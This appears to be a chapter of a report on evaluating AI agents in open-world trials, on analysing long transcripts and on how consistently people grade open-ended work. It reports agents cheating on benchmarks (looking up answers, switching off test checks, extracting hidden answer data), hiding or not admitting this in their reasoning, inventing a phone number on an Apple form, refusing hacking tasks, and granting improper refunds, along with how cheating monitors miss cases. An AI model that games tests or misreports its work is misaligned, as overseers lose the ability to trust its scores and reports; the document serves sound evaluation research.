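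The latest figures come from an SFGATE reporter's account of a September visit, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales fell far short of the cost of running the model. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. One clerk told another magazine that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager".

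These losses are weaker evidence against the agent than they look. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and nobody gave a person the same lease and $100,000 for comparison. Some of the money may have gone on opening stock and fittings. Petersson's claim about the vending machine has the same weakness, because Andon Labs didn't have a person run an identical machine next to it.

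### Anthropic's C compiler

Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and by that standard the store has failed so far. Someone who only wanted to know whether an agent could hire staff, deal with suppliers and keep a shop open for five months might call it a success.

The same problem caused a bigger argument in February 2026, when Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who had found the grading faults in CORE-Bench, used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler from scratch. The compiler cost about $20,000 in model use. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and passed a large share of the standard compiler tests. But Kapoor and colleagues note a complaint that, as supplied, it failed to compile "hello world", the one-line greeting program that beginners write first.

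Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, and critics saw a compiler that no competent engineer would release, descriptions that can both be true. The trial was strong evidence that agents could work productively for a long time on a well-specified task. It was much weaker evidence that they could produce software people would want to use, which also has to be reliable, easy to maintain and simple to install.

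Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which ability a trial measures and which claims would follow from success. For example, Carlini could have announced that the trial would succeed if the compiler built a working kernel, and that the trial wouldn't test speed or ease of use. The "hello world" complaint would then have been a useful finding about the product, but not a reason to call the trial a failure. Doing this before the run is important because afterwards developers and critics can each choose a standard that supports their view of the result.

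### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues followed this advice in the first trial of CRUX, their project for running open-world evaluations regularly. To succeed, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The agent had to obtain security certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers.

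The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had almost complete control of a virtual Mac and had accounts for email, Apple's developer tools and GitHub. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 of model use. The team then did two dry runs to find faults in the setup, stopping before submission to avoid wasting Apple reviewers' time.

The agent could ask for help at any time. The team would count avoidable requests against it, but not requests for help with things like CAPTCHAs. This distinction matters because help can turn a failure into a success. In another trial that Kapoor and colleagues describe, agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Two agents working alone failed and produced fake solutions, but one of them succeeded when a person guided it.

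In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app 10 days later without substantial objection, so the trial couldn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent for only one intervention, when it couldn't find login details they had given it earlier. They attribute the other four to Apple's rules, such as the requirement that a person approve the release, or to a crash in OpenClaw. They admit that blaming the crash on the software was a judgement call.

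The agent made its other error without human help, and nobody noticed it until later. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered one reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that they may have encouraged this by counting requests for help. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its App Store pictures has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so the trial's measure of success is weak evidence of the app's quality.

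The whole trial cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app cost only $25. Almost all of the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent handed the checks to subagents (copies of the model given small jobs) and shortened its notes. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400. Waking the agent once a day would have been cheaper still, so publishing an app this way need not cost $1,000.

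### How much does one success prove?

The app trial shows that an agent could get an app into the App Store with very little help. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would succeed in one run out of 20 on average, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a single success rules out only rates below 5%.

The general rule is simple if the runs are independent and all have the same chance of success. When all n runs succeed, the lowest plausible success rate is

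0.05^(1/n)

and when all n runs fail, the highest plausible rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Number of runs | If all succeed, the rate is at least | If all fail, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. To show that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, evaluators would need 59 successes in a row, which would cost $59,000 at $1,000 a run.

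Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether Apple should prepare for a flood of apps made by agents, and they warned the company four weeks before publishing. One success was enough to justify the warning, because even if only one attempt in 20 succeeded, each published app would cost about $500 in development and submission, which a spammer who made money from the apps might accept.

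The 5% bound is also valid only if the trial would have been published whatever its result. If five teams each try a task on which agents succeed 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one team succeeds, and if only successful teams publish, readers will see only successes. Announcing a trial in advance would help with this problem as well as with the choice of standard.

A single genuine success shows that an agent can do a task, but a failure might only mean that the agent needed a better scaffold or another attempt.

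### Shadow evaluations

The hardest of the three trials, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), ended in failure. Much of the debate about how fast AI will advance depends on whether agents can do AI research themselves. Most tests of this give the agent a number to improve, such as a model's score or its training speed. The researchers wanted a test in which the agent had to decide what would count as an answer. They could have submitted papers written by agents to a conference, but conference reviews are unreliable and a developer can hide rejections.

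Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent the main question of each paper, without the paper itself, and the papers' authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent can't have memorised the answer or look it up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

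One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality, and combine traits such as formality and cheerfulness, by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data changes in harmless ways, and it should work without access to the right answers.

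Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. It had six days (five, plus a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit to rent processors for AI experiments. It could also ask other AI systems to review its drafts. The team fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no scientific advice.

On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and reported their negative results honestly. Their early ideas resembled the human authors' early ideas, and both papers contained small findings that interested the graders. But neither paper came close to answering its question. The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from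 inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours studying the logs and identified five failures.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what is publishable | Both agents relied mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
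| Uncreative responses to problems | After bad reviews, they added caveats and made narrower claims |
| Not starting again | One agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never tried a new one, with over 100 hours left |
| Poor use of time and money | Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 |
| Drifting away from instructions | Both papers broke the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread |

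By the rule for small samples, two failures exclude only success rates above about 78%. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper three times out of four would still fail twice in a row 6% of the time. The two runs also shared a model, a scaffold and most of their instructions, so one hidden fault in the setup could have caused both failures. The scores alone therefore don't show that agents can't do this kind of research.

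The logs make that conclusion more plausible because the agents behaved the same way repeatedly within each run. Across some fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer working from the agents' own setup never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents kept revising and never went back to look for a new approach. This pattern is better evidence of a real weakness than two low scores, though researchers reading a long log can find what they expect to find.

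To guard against hindsight bias, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions before the runs. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except the bug in OpenClaw. The collaborators' predictions about the agents' judgement were more accurate, as 10 of the 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take.

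### The check with a second model

OpenClaw might have been the problem, so the team repeated the alarm question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its developer's own scaffold, OpenAI's Codex. The time limit and the $3,000 were the same. This agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were too small, it contributed nothing new, and the figures in its draft were badly formatted.

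It did the opposite with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure, poor awareness of resources. That is reasonable, but a category that covers both spending too little and too much is easy to confirm. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it adds little evidence about other research questions because it used one of the same two questions.

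Two of the five runs were early trials of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and their results were too poor to send to the graders. Even after five independent failures, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, in the original trial because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. No results from these follow-ups seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the trial's findings are about models that newer ones have since replaced.

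### Graders who knew the source

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They also coauthored the evaluation, and one member of the team that ran it had coauthored the original alarm paper. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate.

David Africa's review contains a trace of this problem. In a side comment that he wouldn't have put in a real review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Such a grader could mark down an agent that found a good but different answer. But Africa's main criticisms don't depend on his own approach. He objected that the agent had picked its personality traits by hand and had measured them by counting typical words, after training the model on text full of those words. Any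 reader can also check Nguyen's complaint about proof by example. Bias might explain a 2 that should have been a 3, but it probably doesn't explain why two papers fell this far below the standard.

The team could reduce the bias by hiding who wrote each paper, as METR did when it mixed old human patches with those from AI models. To do this, they would need human researchers to spend six days on the same questions. That would also fix a bigger problem, the lack of a human comparison. The original researchers had months and used far more computing power, and leading conferences reject most human submissions too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This is a good reason to doubt that more time would have saved the papers, but it doesn't show how a capable researcher would have done in six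 days.

### TasteVal: better than the experts at choosing experiments

Two months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) seemed to find the opposite. It compared models with human experts on eight research tasks and found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did. Jaffe and Sherburn describe research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* doesn't test how well a model picks problems, because it gives the model a fixed one.

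The model under test chooses an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it and returns the results. The model then draws conclusions and chooses the next experiment. TasteVal measures how much computing these experiments take to reach a given score. If an expert needs 23 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model is 2.3 times as efficient.

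That was the average result for Opus 5.5. The comparison was demanding because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task. But the estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be slight or very large. The tasks are also secret, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from judging how much they resemble real research.

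| | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question and write a paper | Reach a high score on a fixed research problem |
| Who writes the code | The agent under test | A separate coding agent |
| Who or what decides success | The authors of the original paper | The score, and the computing needed to reach it |
| Human comparison | None under the same conditions | The best expert attempt on each task |
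| Number of tasks | 2 | 8 |

The two results are compatible, because a model could be excellent at choosing the next experiment towards a fixed target and still fail to notice that the target was wrong. In TasteVal a higher score is always better, so the model never has to decide what would count as a good answer. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to make that decision themselves, and they settled for weak evidence and narrow claims.

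Progress between models may also explain part of the difference. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5 would help separate the two explanations.

Other recent tests suggest that the kind of task matters even for newer models. In November 2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the ones he had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In August, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with one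 another an estimated 77% of the time, so even a model that perfectly imitated one of them would have scored well below 100%.

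## How are transcripts of long tasks analysed?

In the shadow evaluations, researchers spent more than a hundred hours studying the logs of a handful of runs. Nobody can do that for a large benchmark. The 21,730 runs that Kapoor and colleagues carried out for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard produced 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. Evaluators therefore read a sample closely, define what they are looking for, and use software or AI models to find it in the rest.

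### What a transcript contains

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues divide a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it starts, including the task, the rules and a description of its tools. The execution is a loop in which the model writes reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, and gets back a result or an error message. A long run can repeat this loop thousands of times. The outputs are the agent's final answer and the record of how the grader marked it.

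A pass or fail mark reduces a long transcript to a single bit. Suppose two agents fail to repair a program, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted a whole branch of the project's code. Both score zero, though an employer would much prefer the agent that made the syntax error.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing transcripts: choose which conclusion the analysis should test, check that the record is complete enough to test it, validate the labels against human judgement, and measure how the labelled behaviour relates to success.

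An analysis of transcripts might be used to conclude that a score reflects real ability, that the ability carries over to real use, or that the agent acted safely during the task. Which errors matter depends on the conclusion. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can check every flagged transcript by hand, so false alarms do little harm, but a missed case could be serious. Someone estimating how much a habit lowers an agent's success rate has to worry about both false alarms and missed cases.

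Analyses often fail because the transcript is incomplete. For example, a reader can't tell whether an agent broke the rules without seeing them, and they may be spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider's instructions.

### Seven steps and an example

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure and applies it to a real case in which models did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking tasks. In these tasks, an agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag.

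| Step | What they did in the example |
|---|---|
| State the purpose | Asked whether something had distorted the scores |
| Organise the logs | Removed empty and incomplete runs, leaving 1,247 transcripts from four models |
| Explore | Read low-scoring runs and searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" |
| Refine the question | Asked how often models had refused the task |
| Build a scanner (an automated search for a pattern) | Wrote definitions of refusal for an AI model to apply |
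| Validate the scanner | Compared its labels with a researcher's |
| Use the results | Counted refusals for each model |

For exploratory reading, Dubois and colleagues suggest including passes and failures, long and short runs, and runs that nearly hit a limit. They also recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. A purely random sample easily misses rare behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contain it, a random sample of 100 will miss it 74% of the time.

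The keyword search found a few refusals but missed others. Models refused in many different words, and some avoided the task without saying so.

### Drafting and testing the categories

Many researchers turn their notes into categories using grounded theory, a method that social scientists developed in the 1960s. The analyst first attaches a short description to each incident, such as "retries without re-checking", and then groups similar descriptions into categories. The analyst then reads more transcripts and revises the categories to fit them, stopping when new transcripts no longer produce new categories, a point called saturation.

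Each category then needs a definition that other people can apply. Dubois and colleagues settled on four: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). A yes-or-no label would not have distinguished an agent that hesitated and then did the work from one that did nothing.

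Testing category definitions on new material shows whether people understand them the same way. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of agent behaviour from 565 descriptions in research papers. Two of the researchers used 30 new sentences to find and clarify ambiguous definitions, then independently labelled another 20. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 on the ten broad categories and 0.72 on the 46 narrower ones. An AI model's agreement with the main human coder was 0.74 on the broad categories and 0.71 on the narrower ones. These figures are encouraging, but 20 sentences is a very small test, and sentences from published papers are much tidier than raw transcripts.

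### Having a model apply the definitions

In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and then narrowing what they flag as people check the results. It is easier to remove false alarms than to discover a kind of behaviour that the reviewers never flagged. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task, because they had been mistaking legitimate methods for shortcuts.

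CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the finished system, in which three AI models read each transcript and look for known kinds of cheating, with an "other" category for anything new. They give each detection a confidence from 1 to 10 and list the messages that support it. CAISI reported only detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

In the refusal study, some AI reviewers carried on with the hacking task instead of labelling it. Others report things that aren't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues advise making reviewers cite the relevant passage.

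### Checking the labels

To find out how far to trust a scanner, evaluators label some transcripts by hand and compare their labels with the scanner's. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour. Recall is the share of transcripts containing the behaviour that the scanner flags.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner flags 40, including 9 of the 10. Its recall is 9/10, or 90%, but its precision is only 9/40, or 22.5%. It labels 968 transcripts correctly, while a scanner that never flagged anything would label 990 correctly despite missing all the cheating. Evaluators should therefore report precision and recall, and not just overall accuracy.

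Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is in the validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a balanced selection from each category, which makes sense because a random selection might contain no cheating. But if half of the transcripts in the validation set contained cheating, the scanner in this example would have a precision of about 97%. Evaluators who use a balanced set need to adjust for how common the behaviour is in ordinary use before estimating how many alarms will be false there.

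On 400 labelled samples, the refusal scanner had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1, but a single researcher had supplied the labels. The team then noticed that some models gave up by claiming that a task was unsolvable. They added this to the definition of indirect refusal and checked the scanner against the validation set again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final definition on transcripts that were not used to refine it.

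Under the last of their principles, evaluators with reliable labels should first count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheated only in runs that failed anyway, cheating didn't raise the score. Comparing success rates with and without a behaviour can also suggest what helps. In the Leaderboard runs, agents that checked their own work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may not have caused the success, because agents may find it easier to check their work on easy tasks. To establish the cause, evaluators would have to run an experiment in which they made some agents check their work and kept others from doing so.

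### The airline case

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to τ-Bench Airline, the part of τ-bench where the agent must follow an airline's written policy. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The score was the chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has c successes in n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

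C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to pick five attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts gets 56/252, or 22%, so the measure is hard on agents that are usually right.

Researchers checking a set of 50 customer-service tasks began with those that almost every agent failed and those that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a problem with the task. They then gave AI reviewers the full record of each failed run and asked whether the agent had followed the policy and done what the customer asked. If it had, the reviewers were asked whether the failure came from the answer key, the database or an unclear instruction. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of them.

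| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The agent should cancel a booking that the policy says it can't cancel |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer confuses the direction of the flight |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The upgrade tool changes the price but not the cabin |

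Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had scored only about 1.6% on those tasks.

Leaving out tasks that agents fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the doubling is only as convincing as the judgement that the 25 tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their analysis. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were among the 25. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 12. The faults are therefore probably real, though the teams disagreed about nine tasks. The method also looked only at failed runs, so it couldn't find tasks that were too easy to pass.

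The AI reviewers would not have been accurate enough without human review. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that people judged faulty (recall 0.92, precision 0.66). Deleting every task it flagged would have discarded 12 good ones. Some critics object that using AI models to read transcripts creates another system to evaluate. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one behaviour in a finished transcript is easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps. This reply is convincing for behaviour as visible as a refusal, but less so when the verdict depends on interpreting an airline's policy.

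The score also didn't show how agents failed. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. An AI reviewer looked for cases in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, though this is a rough estimate from only 13 tasks. The benchmark gives the same score to an agent that gives away money as to one that fails harmlessly, but real customers would soon learn which agents they could persuade.

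### Shortcuts and grading faults

Transcripts have also shown that some agents passed without doing the intended work. NIST calls it cheating when an agent exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found successful cheating on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How the agent succeeded | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
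| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench | Crashed a server without using the specified weakness | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, since the search will have missed some cases. Shortcuts that are rare on average can still distort a comparison between models, because they may be concentrated in a few of them. According to NIST, three of the looked-up Cybench answers came from GPT-5, one from o3, and none from the other models.

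CAISI's instructions were partly to blame. It hadn't told agents not to look up Cybench answers online. Its CVE-Bench rules were too strict and banned looking up any further information, although a human expert would normally download the program's source code. CAISI has since rewritten the rules and taken its coding tests offline.

The treatment of cheating mattered more than anything else in METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

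| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR could tell from the transcripts that the score was unreliable, but couldn't use them to work out a reliable one.

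Transcripts also expose scores that are too low. Besides the faults in CORE-Bench's grading, Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that an instruction not to guess led some models to leave the answer blank even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was enough.

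Evaluators sometimes discover a fault in time to discard the results. After paying for runs on τ-Bench Airline, the Leaderboard team found in the logs that one scaffold's instructions included examples from the benchmark, so it dropped that scaffold from the analysis.

### Tools for searching transcripts

The Leaderboard team used Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, in which an AI model reads each transcript and looks for whatever the user describes. AISI built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* notes that Inspect Scout is open source. Inspect Scout can also run simple text searches.

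Having a model read every transcript becomes expensive for a company whose agents run all day. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which splits each transcript into steps and converts each step's text into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar text have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups similar steps into clusters, and an AI model names each cluster after reading only a few examples. Users can check how often a cluster occurs or search the full text for an error message. This works well for behaviour that has recognisable wording, such as a failed command. Indirect refusals would probably be much harder to find, since the keyword search in the refusal study missed some.

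### What the analysis can miss

The longest transcripts are too long for a person to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues report that records of open-world evaluations can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading 100 million tokens would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Automated searches can't be guaranteed to find everything important. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs so that others can examine them, and having a second agent monitor the run as it happens. A second agent might have caught the made-up phone number before it reached Apple.

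It is also hard to measure how much a search has missed. AISI estimated its cheating monitor's miss rate by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. That is a sensible check, but it can't cover kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

Failure categories depend partly on who draws them up. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had AI models develop categories from transcripts that human experts had already analysed. On three benchmarks, the AI categories covered between 74% and 91% of the human ones, though these figures are less certain because an AI model judged which categories matched. The AI models also found categories that the experts didn't have, such as an agent announcing a new plan and never carrying it out. The experts had sorted failures by the part of the agent's thinking that went wrong, so their scheme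 had no natural place for a gap between planning and acting. Neither list is definitive, and a third analyst might well produce a different one.

Fixed categories can also go out of date. Dar warns that when agents' behaviour changes, old clusters can give an outdated picture of new data. An "other" category helps, as long as someone reads what goes into it.

A model's written reasoning may not show what led to an action. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on its hacking tasks at least sometimes. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models' reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for that step, because it determines when to reason at length. In other cases, a model wrote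 that an action might be cheating and then took it anyway.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half of the time. A transcript is therefore much better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. The recorded commands can show that an agent opened a file containing the answers, but if its reasoning never mentions the file, an evaluator can't conclude that it solved the task without using the answers.

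## How consistently do people grade open-ended work?

A transcript can show how an agent wrote a market report, but someone still has to judge whether the report is good. Competent people often disagree about that, and the more they disagree, the more a model's score depends on who graded it.

### Four grading formats

Graders usually give open-ended work a score, accept or reject it, compare it with another piece, or mark it against a rubric.

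People use rating scales differently, so a strict grader's 5 out of 10 and a generous grader's 7 can express the same opinion. An accept-or-reject decision avoids the scale and resembles what editors and employers do with real work. But it doesn't distinguish work that almost passes from work that fails badly, and a slightly stricter grader can reverse the decision on any piece near the threshold.

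In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two pieces of work and picks the better one, so graders don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means or what counts as good enough. But evaluators don't learn how much better the winner was, or whether either piece was usable.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions, such as whether a report's totals are right and whether it names its sources. These are easier to answer consistently than a question about overall quality, but the grade leaves out whatever the rubric's author didn't think of, so a report could meet every criterion and still recommend a foolish investment.

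### Mistakes and differences in standards

When one grader accepts a report and another rejects it, the first may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong total. Or both may have noticed the same things but weighed them differently, because one wants accurate figures and the other needs charts that will impress a client. Evaluators should try to reduce mistakes, but if they train graders to apply the same standards, they lose evidence that the work suits some users better than others.

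Showing graders each other's reasons can help to tell missed errors from differences in taste. A grader who missed a wrong total will usually change their verdict after seeing it, but one who dislikes the charts probably won't.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people grading at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Suppose two graders, A and B, each judge the same 100 pieces of work.

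| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 20 |
| A rejects | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 pieces, or 70%. A accepts 60% of the work and B accepts 50%. If they made their decisions independently at those rates, both would accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the pieces and both would reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

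which here is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The graders achieved 40% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

The correction matters most when nearly all the work gets the same verdict. Suppose each grader accepts 92 of the 100 pieces, and both accept 85 and both reject 1. They agree 86% of the time, but chance alone would give about 85%, so kappa is only 0.05 and the graders barely agree about which pieces are bad.

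### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, the conference whose standard the agents' research papers failed to meet, has twice tested how consistent its reviewers are. In 2014, its programme chairs had two separate committees review about 10% of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses that experiment in detail. The 2021 chairs repeated it with more papers and didn't tell the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeat. The chairs didn't report kappa, but it can be calculated from their counts.

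| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The two committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. Most of the papers they agreed on were ones they both rejected. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

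The 2021 figures also slightly overstate agreement, because they count every withdrawn paper as an agreement. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing their first reviews. Without those papers, the committees' disagreement rate rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to about 0.31.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written, and got feedback on 99 of the papers. In 48% of the replies, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. Some disagreements arose because one committee missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had noticed.

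Agreeing on the best papers was harder still. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only 3 were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one. Evaluators should expect more disagreement about which models do outstanding work than about which do bad work.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of each reviewer's score was personal opinion. They treated a score as the sum of three parts:

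score = quality that all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's opinion of this paper

Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 1.28 for reviewers' shared judgment, 0.24 for differences in leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion that other reviewers didn't share. Leniency accounted for only about 9% of the variation. After they corrected for it, half of what remained was individual opinion.

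Reviewers can agree completely and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. The pair also compared the scores of 414 accepted papers with the papers' citations seven years later and found almost no correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. This suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, though citations are a crude measure of quality and the accepted papers had a narrower range of scores.

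One committee's acceptance is therefore weak evidence about a paper written by an agent. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues did not use such committees, but they had only one grader per paper, so they couldn't measure agreement between graders.

### GDPval

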